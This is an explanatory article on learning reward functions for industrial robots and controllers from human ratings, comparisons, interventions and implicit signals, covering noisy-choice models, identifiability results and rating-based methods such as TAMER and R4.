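# Learning Reward Functions from Ratings and Implicit Human Feedback in Adaptive Industrial Systems

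## What it means to learn a reward from how people behave

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. In most applications an engineer writes the scoring rule beforehand, but the rule can also be inferred from the ratings people give, when they stop a machine, which suggestions they reject, or the pulse and facial expression of someone working next to it. Researchers have tried this on adaptive industrial systems, equipment that changes its behaviour while it runs, such as a collaborative robot on an assembly line, a plant controller, a building's heating system or a program that recommends repairs. An "operator" here is anyone who supervises such a system, works beside it or depends on its service.

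### A robot that hands over parts

Take a robot arm that picks gears from a tray and hands them to a worker, who fits them into a housing. Many times a second a computer reads the state of the scene: where the worker's hand is, how fast it is moving, what the gripper holds. It then selects an action, such as moving the arm, waiting or opening the gripper. The rule by which it selects an action in each state is the policy. A reward function gives a number to each combination of state and action, and training looks for the policy that collects the highest total. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this total, the return, as

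r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot acts, the scene changes, a reward arrives, the algorithm adjusts the policy, and the cycle starts again. Because training maximises a sum, a small reward that the robot can collect every second may outweigh a large one that it can collect only once.

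The factory cannot directly measure how good a handover is, so its engineers hand-design a proxy, a reward made of quantities they can measure. Suppose they choose parts per hour minus 20 points for each contact between arm and worker (all figures here are invented). A brisk style of handover delivers 118 parts an hour without contact, so it scores 118. A patient style waits until the worker has put down the screwdriver. It delivers 112 parts an hour, but once an hour the worker steadies the gripper with a fingertip, which the sensor counts as a contact, so it scores 92. The worker may still much prefer the patient style, because the brisk arm arrives at chest height while the worker's hands are full and makes the worker lean back every time. The proxy has no term for leaning back, and it deducts points for a harmless touch.

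An engineer who chooses a robot's handover method by counting simulated contacts can end up with the one people like least. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods in a simulator that counted a delivery as unsafe if the robot touched a motionless model of a hand. Contact-Handover had the fewest such failures, 3.6% of trials, and the second-highest success rate, 66.2%. The team then tested all four methods on a physical arm with 30 people, who rated Contact-Handover lowest for comfort and for safety. Taste is probably only part of the explanation. The method's success rate also fell to 56.7% on the real arm, the lowest of the four, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to sensor noise and calibration errors. People may have disliked it because it failed so often.

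Speed and comfort can improve together, as in the user study of *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025), where handovers were shorter and more comfortable when the robot adapted to the receiver's motion than when it held the object still. But when the two conflict, the engineer has no formula for the trade-off. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, thought it unclear which quantities capture a fluid handover, and noted that people slow down when they pass things to children or the elderly. They had their robot estimate the reward from human judgements.

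A reward model is a function fitted to human feedback and then used as the reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the usual procedure as two alternating phases. The system gathers feedback on some of its behaviour and fits the reward model to it, then trains the policy against that model. Separating the phases is useful because no worker could score every movement of a robot arm. Once a reward model has learned from 200 handovers that people have judged, it can score the next 20,000 without anyone watching, but its errors carry over to those scores too.

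### How engineers write rewards, and which ones to keep

Even experts seem to design reward functions mostly by guesswork, so they may also make mistakes like the one in the gear example. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for self-driving research. Researchers behind eight publications described their process, and all eight had adjusted weights or terms until the car drove acceptably.

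Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a toy problem. An animal on a small grid must stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Food and water are in different corners. Participants had an hour, and 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid, usually when food and water were far apart. One participant gave 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative values for the two thirsty states. Each number looks sensible as a grade for a situation, but when the rewards are added up over time, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. Most participants (83%) graded situations this way, and only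 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. An engineer who rewards a handover robot for every second its gripper is near the worker's hand would be making the same error, because the best policy might be to hover there and never release the object.

Since then, language models have taken over much of the drafting of reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes candidate reward functions as code, trains a policy on each and revises the code based on the results. This speeds up trial and error and is good at finding high-scoring policies, but it does not correct flaws in the score. In a simulation of scratching a patient's itch, one policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks,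 nine of 67 trained policies passed the same 75% mark, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.

The same two studies also give good reasons to keep some engineered rewards. In the grid problem, the plain measure of success, one point for each step spent fed, was enough for every algorithm on offer. The trouble came from what people added to it, and 97% of them added something. The care task shows the limits of human judgement. When two of the study's authors rated videos of robots for whether the task was done, their ratings followed the benchmark score closely on simple manipulation (a correlation of 0.78) but only weakly on the care tasks (0.36). The study attributes this to contact force not being visible on video. Two raters are very few, but the point hardly depends on them, because a force sensor would have caught the 3 kilonewtons at once and a person watching the clip might not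 have.

It therefore makes sense to learn from people only what instruments cannot measure. Energy cost, scrap rate, cycle time and contact force can all be metered, which is easier and more reliable than asking for opinions. Limits on force and speed should not be in the reward at all, because a policy can violate them if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere. They belong in guardrails, which are fixed limits on actions that learning cannot change. People can then teach the system whether the arm comes too early, whether it crowds the worker, and whether the order of the parts suits the job. Such judgments can be less consistent, though. The two raters agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (0.83), but less well on whether it had done so naturally (0.54).

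### Deliberate and implicit feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit feedback by its purpose. Explicit feedback is communication meant as feedback, as when a worker presses a thumbs-down button. Implicit feedback is a side effect of actions directed at other ends, as when a worker shifts a parts tray out of a robot arm's reach just to get on with the job. The system can learn from such actions only by observing them. Implicit feedback is plentiful and requires no extra effort from the worker, but it is ambiguous, since the worker may have moved the tray because of the arm or for an unrelated reason, such as making room for a cup.

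Two kinds of implicit feedback are especially common in industry. In an intervention, an operator takes over or stops a machine that is acting on its own. In an override, a person rejects or replaces something the system recommended or set, such as a repair or a room temperature. Both may be partly intended to teach, since an operator who knows that the system learns may well stop it to influence what it learns. Kaufmann and colleagues list emergency stops as a supplementary signal, meant to be combined with other feedback because it is not sufficient alone for learning a reward.

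Although ratings are deliberate, they belong with flinches and thermostat settings because they too are only evidence from which a reward function must be inferred. If the worker gives a handover 6 out of 10, the system has the worker's verdict on one event. The rating doesn't show whether the worker took off four points for the speed, the height, the angle of the gear or the previous handover. The system also has no score for the next handover, which will differ in all these respects. It still has to find a function of states and actions that would explain the 6. The task is the same for a heart-rate trace, but it requires a longer chain of assumptions.

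The channels differ mainly in how many innocent explanations compete with the intended one.

| What the person does | What the system records | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rates a finished handover | A score | Satisfaction with this handover, or a habit of marking low |
| Picks the better of two handovers | The choice | A real preference, or a coin-toss between equals |
| Stops the arm or takes over | Time of the stop, state of the scene, the person's own movements afterwards | The arm was doing something wrong, or the worker needed the space |
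| Rejects a recommended repair or resets a temperature | The rejected value and the replacement | Bad advice, or a fact the system lacks, such as a missing spare part |
| Does the assembly in a certain order and at a certain pace | Sequence and timing of steps | A preferred way of working, or the only one the fixture allows |
| Opens, ignores or undoes items on a screen | Clicks, delays, reversals | The item was useless, or the shift was busy |
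| Frowns, smiles or flinches | Video, or an emotion label computed from it | Discomfort with the robot, or a colleague's joke |
| Notices a robot's mistake while wearing electrodes | Brain activity after the event | Recognition of an error, or a movement of the head |
| Works with a sensor on wrist or chest | Heart rate, skin conductance, muscle activity | Stress caused by the robot, or heat and heavy lifting |

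A designer needs a model of how people behave to get from the middle column to the right-hand one. This is most often the noisy-choice model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, add that the same measurement depends on the person's condition, such as how tired they are. They also doubt that a true reward function always exists, since people's judgements can be subjective and inconsistent. A worker who likes the brisk handover at eight in the morning and hates it at four in the afternoon may have a preference that changes, rather than a fixed one they make errors about. A reward model with no input for the time of day or fatigue will average the two responses and suit the worker at neither time.

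### How far industry has got

There is much research on machines that adapt to individual workers, but *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) found no common approach in the 80 works on manufacturing it reviewed. One robot it describes learns the order in which a worker likes to do the steps of a task. Another adjusts its speed to the worker's pace and to stress measured from the heart's electrical activity. *Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) drew on 143 papers and judged that this kind of robot learning "remains in its infancy" in human-centred manufacturing.

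Two reviews from the autumn of 2026 are more specific about what is missing. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, September 2026) surveyed a core of 39 papers. (Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's name for manufacturing that puts the worker's needs first.) The review looked for a system that measures workers' state as they work, uses the measurements to change operational decisions such as schedules and task assignments, and lets workers respond to the changes. It found none that had been publicly documented and validated, though some systems do part of this. One team used wearable sensors to predict the fatigue of 43 workers in a real plant, but only displayed the predictions on a dashboard and didn't use them to change anyone's tasks. One process controller lets humans override it and adjusts the workflow in real time, but it uses data only from machines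 and workpieces. Some robots respond to a worker's mental load, but only by adjusting their own movements, not the plan for the shift.

The search limits how far this finding applies. Pereira and colleagues searched five databases for peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 to 2026. They excluded proprietary systems and unpublished reports, where a manufacturer's working system would most likely be found. Their search also required a term for the worker's state, such as fatigue or cognitive load, together with a term such as scheduling or task allocation. It did not include "robot", "reward" or "reinforcement learning". The search could easily have missed a paper on a robot arm that learns from ratings or a repair tool that learns from rejected advice. The repair tool would not have met the survey's standard anyway, because it senses nothing about the worker's body.

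In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) screened 199 records and kept 20 studies that trained a robot on feedback from real people and measured effects on both the robot and the human. They also ran a virtual-reality experiment on the timing of feedback. The review identifies only three of the 20 studies as concerned with industrial roles. It classes ten as pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and five as larger studies, and notes that the participants in the larger studies did not represent the people who would use the robots. One study measured perceived safety. Coroiu and colleagues also conclude that human feedback alone does not produce a good policy, and that developers usually train the robot in simulation first and then use human feedback to refine it.

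This search also had gaps. It covered only one database, Scopus, for the years 2020 to 2025. The field's vocabulary has not settled, and the query used phrases such as "human feedback" and "user preference", so it might have missed studies that used only terms such as "interventions", "takeovers" or "corrections". The two-way requirement excluded work that measured only how well the robot learned. The restriction to robots excluded heating systems, plant controllers and recommendation tools, where overrides accumulate without anyone having to arrange an experiment.

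## How an action or a judgement becomes evidence about a reward

Suppose the handover robot has two buttons, slow and fast, and the worker presses slow. To learn from this, a designer has to assume what else the worker could have done, how the arm would have moved in each case, and how reliably people pick the option they prefer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) built a general method on these three assumptions in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. It works for both deliberate judgements and implicit feedback, as long as the designer can say what the person was choosing between.

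### Options, movements and noise

The options open to the person form the choice set. A screen may display them, but often they are implicit. For example, a worker who pushes the robot's arm down could have pushed it in any other direction or left it alone. A grounding function then maps each option to a robot movement, because the reward function scores movements, not button presses or pushes.

When a worker compares two recorded handovers, the choice set contains those two recordings, and each already shows a complete path. When a worker physically corrects the arm by pushing it ten centimetres lower, the choice set contains every displacement the worker could have caused at that moment. A push changes only one point of the path, so Jeon and colleagues bend the rest of the planned path smoothly through the new point, keeping its start and end in place. The worker has then chosen the bent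 path over all the paths that other pushes would have produced.

A person watching the arm has only two options, pressing the stop button or doing nothing. The method treats doing nothing as choosing the movement the arm was about to complete, and pressing the button as choosing the movement so far followed by standing still. A stop is therefore evidence that a frozen arm was better than the planned movement, but it doesn't show whether a slower or lower movement would have been better than either. Because people tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it, the method also treats a thumbs-down as a choice of the expected movement over the actual one.

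The last ingredient is the noisy-choice model. It gives each option c in the choice set the probability

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the movement that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options c′. The rationality parameter β expresses how reliably choices follow the reward. At zero, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint: the chosen movement must score at least as high as all the others.

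Jeon and colleagues argue for this formula by considering a person who often misses the best option but on average comes within some fixed distance of it. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the noisy-choice formula has the highest entropy, so it builds in the least extra information about the person. That makes it a sensible default for a designer who knows nothing more about the worker's mistakes, though this argument doesn't show that the mistakes follow this pattern.

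### Three presses of the slow button

Under hypothesis A, slow handovers have reward 1 and fast ones have reward 0. Hypothesis B is the reverse. The two are equally probable before the worker touches the panel. After the worker acts, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that action under the hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

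With β = 1, a worker who fits hypothesis A presses slow with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and a worker who fits B with probability 0.27. Three presses in a row have probability 0.73³ ≈ 0.39 under A and 0.27³ ≈ 0.02 under B, which raises the probability of A to about 0.95. With β = 0.2, the worker's choices are closer to random. The probabilities of a single press are 0.55 under A and 0.45 under B, so three presses raise the probability of A only to about 0.65, and reaching 0.95 would take 15. The same three presses lead to different conclusions only because the designer set a different β.

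The same calculation works for other kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices, with a separate β for each kind. Suppose the only feedback is that the worker stopped one fast handover. The designer must then also assign a reward to a halted handover. If that reward is 0.5 under both hypotheses and β is 1, the stop raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.62. If the reward is −3, because someone has to restart the line, the stop is stronger evidence and raises the probability to about 0.73.

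Multiplying the probabilities of the choices is correct only if the choices are independent given the reward. A worker who sets the panel to slow on Monday and never touches it again has made one choice. If a system counts each of the next 500 handovers as a separate choice, it will assign hypothesis A a probability close to 1 based on a single press.

### When the list of options is wrong

The designer may get an implicit choice set wrong because nobody observes it. For example, the worker may never have noticed the fast button. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

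They then simulated people choosing routes across small grids with patches of lava, and gave the learning system a wrong list of the routes each person could choose from. In each of five kinds of error, the median loss was zero, because the inferred reward usually led to a route as good as the one a correct list would have produced. The worst cases came when each list contained routes missing from the other and the best route was on the system's list but not on the person's. The system then inferred that the person had rejected the best route, and in extreme cases it learned the opposite of the true reward. On a production line, a worker may accept fast handovers all day because the slow setting requires a supervisor's password. If the system assumes that the worker could have chosen the slow setting, it will treat every accepted handover as evidence that the worker prefers speed.

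The rule for translating feedback into a reward also affects what the system learns. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) converted approvals, corrections, rankings and gaze into one penalty function for a simulated robot that must not break vases, and different formats produced different penalties. In the ranking format, the person picks the safer of two actions, or picks at random if they are equally safe. The system labels the other action as severely harmful either way, even when both are harmless. The noisy-choice model would treat the same pick as weak evidence, and random picks would cancel out over many repetitions.

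### Weights, features and whole sequences of actions

Real systems have more than two hypotheses. A common simplification is a linear reward, in which the designer lists measurable features of a movement and the reward is their weighted sum:

r = w₁ × speed + w₂ × height + w₃ × distance from the worker's body

Learning the reward then means finding the weights. A full Bayesian calculation assigns a probability to every combination of weights, which is often too slow, so many systems use maximum likelihood, which keeps only the combination that makes the observed choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for pairwise comparisons, this amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the differences between the two options' features. If a worker prefers the slower handover in eight comparisons out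 of ten, and nothing else differs between the options, the fitted gap in reward at β = 1 is ln(8/2), or about 1.39. If the worker prefers it all ten times, maximum likelihood gives no finite answer, because a larger gap always fits better. A Bayesian calculation avoids this because its starting probabilities are low for extreme values.

The predictions depend only on the difference in reward between the two handovers in a pair, so adding 100 points to every handover changes none of them. If both handovers in every pair arrive at the same height, the data contain no information about the weight on height.

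Inverse reinforcement learning extends the reasoning to a person who is doing the task. The algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the actions the person took in each state. Here, the value of an action includes its later consequences. For example, fetching the housing first may take extra time now but save a walk later. For each candidate set of weights, the algorithm therefore works out how someone with those priorities would act. It compares this with the person's actual behaviour, adjusts the weights and repeats the process.

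Kaufmann and colleagues list several weaknesses of this approach compared with asking for feedback on the machine's own behaviour. It needs good demonstrations, the machine can't easily outperform the person who gave them, and people often don't demonstrate what they would want from a machine. For example, someone who passes gears to a colleague quickly may want a robot to pass them slowly.

### A missing feature

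In the gear example, the worker leaned back because the fast arm arrived at chest height. Suppose the reward model has a weight for speed but none for height. Since the fast handovers are also the high ones, the worker's choices will produce a strong weight against speed. The robot slows down and the worker is content. The error becomes apparent only when an engineer changes the slow path to arrive at chest height too.

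*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The model's only feature was distance to the table. When a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, a standard method with a fixed β attributed the correction to table distance, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

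To fix this, they estimate β separately for every push. The software calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the table distance by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, the push was probably about something else, so the estimate of β falls and the weights hardly change. If the two pushes are similar, the weights change as usual. The robot still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright, but it avoids learning something false about the table.

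The method can fail when a feature missing from its model is correlated with one the model includes. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for. From one starting position, the system correctly found that none of its hypotheses explained the movements well. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop on the table, which the model did have a feature for. For one of these paths, the system concluded with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

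Adding more features only partly solves the problem. Bobu and colleagues expect richer models to make the fault harder to detect, because some combination of weights will explain almost any single push. Ruling out every combination may take many more pushes. A designer can speed this up by varying the situations, for instance with slow handovers at chest height and fast ones at the waist.

### What perfect data leave open

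Many different reward functions will fit the data even if the model has every relevant feature, the worker follows the noisy-choice formula exactly and the data are unlimited.

The simplest ambiguity is the scale of the reward. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so a worker with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 5 and 0 and β = 0.2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that assuming the wrong β leaves the ranking of all policies intact, and that no other error in the noisy-choice model is guaranteed to do so (Theorem 57). If β is known, a person's mistakes show how strong their preference is. A worker who picks slow 95% of the time has a stronger preference than one who picks it 60% of the time, whereas the choices of a worker who never errs show only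 which option they prefer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise for comparisons between pieces of behaviour (Theorems 3.8 and 3.10), and warn that the advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

A second ambiguity comes from potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

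new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 10 when the gripper is near the worker's hand and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The robot then gets 9 extra points for arriving at the hand, loses 1 for each further step there, and loses 10 for leaving. These discounted extras add up to zero over a complete visit, so the robot gains nothing by hovering at the hand, unlike in the flawed design that rewarded it for every second there. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are best. It also leaves a noisy chooser's behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from watching the worker whether the extra terms belong to the worker's reward.

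There is a third ambiguity if the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the state and the action. Suppose releasing the gear leads to a catch nine times in ten and a drop otherwise. A reward of 1 for a catch and −9 for a drop averages zero, and so does a reward of zero for both. A person who weighs actions by their average reward will behave the same under either. Skalse and Abate prove that noisy-choice behaviour determines the reward up to exactly two changes: shaping, and moving reward between an action's outcomes without changing its average (Theorem 45). The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the observer knows the probabilities of all outcomes, the discount factor and β.

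Neither change does any harm in the environment where the data came from, because all the reward functions that fit the data rank the policies identically there. They may rank them differently once the environment changes. If a better gripper drops only one gear in a hundred, releasing is worth an average of 0.90 under the first reward function and still zero under the second. If waiting is worth 0.5, releasing is now better under the first and waiting is better under the second, although no amount of data from the old gripper could have distinguished the two functions. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee survives even a slight change in the outcome probabilities or the discount factor (Theorems 52 to 55). This is a worst-case result, and a learning method biased towards simple reward functions may do much better in practice, but it is still a reason to recheck a learned reward after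 a change of tooling.

Watching the same person under different conditions can remove some of the ambiguity. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), watching one person in one environment leaves the reward with one free number for each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that watching the person in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Their result requires that the reward be the same in both settings and that the person randomise in a specific way, closely related to the noisy-choice model.

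Observing a person in more environments cannot settle the last ambiguity, which is between what the person wants and how the person errs. If β = −1 in the handover example, the worker tends to choose the worse option, and three presses of the slow button give hypothesis B, the preference for fast handovers, a probability of 0.95. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that for any behaviour and any reward function, some way of planning leads from that reward to that behaviour (Theorem 1). The proof is trivial because the theorem allows any planner, including one that ignores the reward.

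Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. A person who wants the opposite and always errs is about as simple to describe as a person who wants the thing and plans sensibly, and some absurd explanations are simpler than both. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the language of the description. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about what counts as an error, because behaviour alone cannot show this. The noisy-choice model makes such an assumption by requiring β to be positive.

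A worker's choices often don't show clearly what the worker prefers, though few engineers will worry that workers consistently choose what they hate. A worker who picks fast handovers at the end of a shift may like speed, may be trying to meet a quota, or may be too tired to think about the choice. The button presses are the same in all three cases, and asking the worker would probably settle the matter sooner than a better algorithm would.

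### How accurate the model of the person has to be

People depart from this formula by planning only a few steps ahead, misjudging how the machine will move and repeating the same mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards in two ways, once with the correct model of each bias and once with the noisy-choice model throughout. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases did. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the four steps they look ahead. The noisy-choice model treats both rewards as in view, so the choice implies that the person values the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one, or more.

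Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that an arbitrarily small difference between assumed and real behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward weights (Theorem 2). But their proof assumes that the person deviates at exactly the actions in the data, which real biases are unlikely to cause. Skalse and Abate obtain a similar result for every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward (Theorem 72). Their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which describe a person who hardly cares about the outcome. A small quirk could reverse the preference inferred for such a person, but the person would lose little from the error.

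Under more natural conditions Hong and colleagues find a reassuring limit (Theorem 3):

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, averaged here over the states that the person visits. The constant c reflects how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the weights move away from their best values. If c is tiny, the limit is too loose to be useful. The theorem requires this fall to have a regular shape, called strong log-concavity, and the data to single out one set of weights. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make the person less likely to prefer it. Hong and colleagues construct a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but in their tests with simulated biases and with human data, small errors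 in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

In practice, the model need only be accurate enough for the decision at hand. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Skalse and Abate show that the noisy-choice model still recovers the best policy as long as the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one and every action has some chance of occurring (Theorem 56). The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. A merely careless worker meets these conditions, but a short-sighted one may not, because the action they take most often may be the wrong one.

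A robot that only has to choose between slow and fast therefore makes the same decision at 0.95 as at 0.65. The value of β matters once the system adds the learned reward to something it can measure, such as output. Suppose that, for the worker who prefers slow in eight comparisons out of ten, slow handovers reduce the line's output by six parts an hour. An engineer has decided that one point of learned reward is worth three parts an hour (again, all figures are invented). At β = 1 the preference is worth 1.39 points, or about four parts an hour, so the robot should be fast. At β = 0.2 it is worth 6.9 points, or about 21 parts an hour, so the robot should be slow.

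Here a wrong β changes the decision, even though it would not change how policies rank under the learned reward alone. One way to avoid this is to compare handovers that differ in output as well as speed. Both weights then come from the same choices, and β cancels out of their ratio. The ratio then reflects how the worker trades comfort against output, and the plant's management may not agree with that trade-off.

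## Ratings and comparisons of finished work

In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a method in which a person watches a machine at work and presses one button to approve of what it is doing and another to disapprove. The software records each press as a number, such as +1 or −1, and assigns it to the state and action the person was reacting to, allowing for reaction time. It learns to predict these numbers by comparing each one with its current prediction for that state and action, then adjusting the prediction to narrow the gap. The machine takes the action with the highest predicted number.

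Unlike rewards, the scores in TAMER are never added up. The method assumes that the person has already considered where an action leads, so the machine only has to do what the person would approve of most at that moment. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that choosing actions this way may not give the best policy when a machine moves continuously. TAMER also needs someone to watch every movement, which a worker fitting gears into a housing can't do.

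Judging a finished piece of behaviour takes less attention. The price is that the software must then work out which moments earned the rating.

### From a rating to a reward

White and colleagues show a person a clip of one or two seconds, and the person puts it in one of n classes, such as bad, acceptable and good. A neural network serves as the reward model and gives a reward to every state and action in the clip. Training repeats five steps:

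1. Add up the predicted rewards in the clip, discounting later ones, to get its predicted return R.
2. Rescale the return to lie between 0 and 1: R̃ = (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where the lowest and highest values come from all the clips rated so far.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into n bands with boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1. If the person rated 40 of 100 clips as bad, the first boundary goes just above the 40 lowest returns, whichever clips those happen to be.
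4. Calculate the probability that the person would put the clip in class i:

   Q(i) = exp(−k(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R̃ − Bⱼ)(R̃ − Bⱼ₊₁))

5. Take −ln Q for the class that the person actually chose, add this up over all clips, and adjust the network to make the total smaller. This total is the cross-entropy loss.

The product in step 4 is negative only when the return lies inside the band, so the class whose band contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant k works like β in the noisy-choice model. The larger k is, the more the software relies on each rating.

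In this example, the bands are 0 to 0.4 for bad, 0.4 to 0.7 for acceptable and 0.7 to 1 for good, and k is 30, the value White and colleagues use to illustrate the formula. A handover with a rescaled return of 0.6 gets a probability of 0.01 for bad, 0.85 for acceptable and 0.14 for good. The clip of this handover adds 0.17 to the loss if the worker rated it acceptable and 1.97 if the worker rated it good. In the second case, training will raise the rewards of the states and actions in the clip.

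Step 3 accounts for low scores that reflect a worker's habit of marking low rather than a bad handover. A strict worker who rates 70% of handovers bad gets a wide bottom band, and a lenient worker gets a narrow one. The reward model then only has to predict which handovers each worker placed in the bottom band.

The best values for the method's several constants vary from task to task. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried five values of k between 0.1 and 10 with simulated ratings, and k = 1 gave the highest average score in four of six settings. At k = 1, all three probabilities in the handover example lie between 0.30 and 0.36, so the software treats a single rating as very weak evidence.

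The number of rating classes also matters. White and colleagues got better results with three to seven classes than with two or eight when one of them rated clips of a simulated running robot. They think people struggle to attach a clear meaning to each class when there are too many. With simulated ratings, more classes helped one walking robot and hurt another.

They also ran a study with 20 people who had not seen the simulated robots before. Each person spent half an hour rating single clips as good or bad and half an hour picking the better of two, in random order. Robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. People gave 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding and less discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. But each comparison covers two clips, so people got through about 17 clips a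 minute when comparing, more than when rating. The ratings were also of the quickest kind, because people chose only between good and bad.

### Ranking one clip from each class

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, do away with the bands. Their method, R4, draws one clip at random from each rating class, calculates the predicted returns and ranks them, with 0 for the lowest. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its class:

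loss = (1/n) × Σ (rank − class)²

Suppose a draw contains an acceptable handover (class 1), a good one (class 2) and a bad one (class 0), and the predicted returns put them in ranks 0, 2 and 1. The acceptable and the bad handover are the wrong way round, and the loss is

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3

Training then adjusts the rewards so that the ranks better match the ratings, and repeats this with many other draws. An ordinary rank stays the same until two returns swap places, so a small change in the rewards usually has no effect on the loss. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually as the returns change. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and one set of soft ranks is 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

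Kharyal and colleagues argue that the older loss pulls every clip towards the middle of its band, so two good handovers end up with nearly the same return even if one was much better. This is roughly true of the middle classes but false for the outermost ones, because the squared terms in the formula cancel. With five equal bands and k = 30, the probability of the top class rises from 0.76 at the centre of the top band to 0.92 at its upper edge, so the loss keeps pushing returns upwards. R4 puts neither kind of pressure on clips within a class.

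Suppose a worker has rated 100 handovers as good, acceptable or bad. By R4's main theorem (Theorem 1), the reward functions with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that give every good handover a higher return than every acceptable one, and every acceptable handover a higher return than every bad one. Kharyal and colleagues call this solution "complete and minimal" because it includes all such functions and no others. The worker's true reward function is therefore among them, but so are many others, and the theorem doesn't show which one the training will find or how it will score a handover that nobody has rated.

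The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward, that the ranking is exact and that the ratings contain no mistakes. A second theorem relaxes the assumption about the ranking. In a factory, the assumption about mistakes matters most. If the worker presses "bad" by accident even once after a good handover, the true reward function no longer matches the ratings. A sufficiently flexible model will then fit the mistaken rating, and the theorem's set will contain only functions that fit it.

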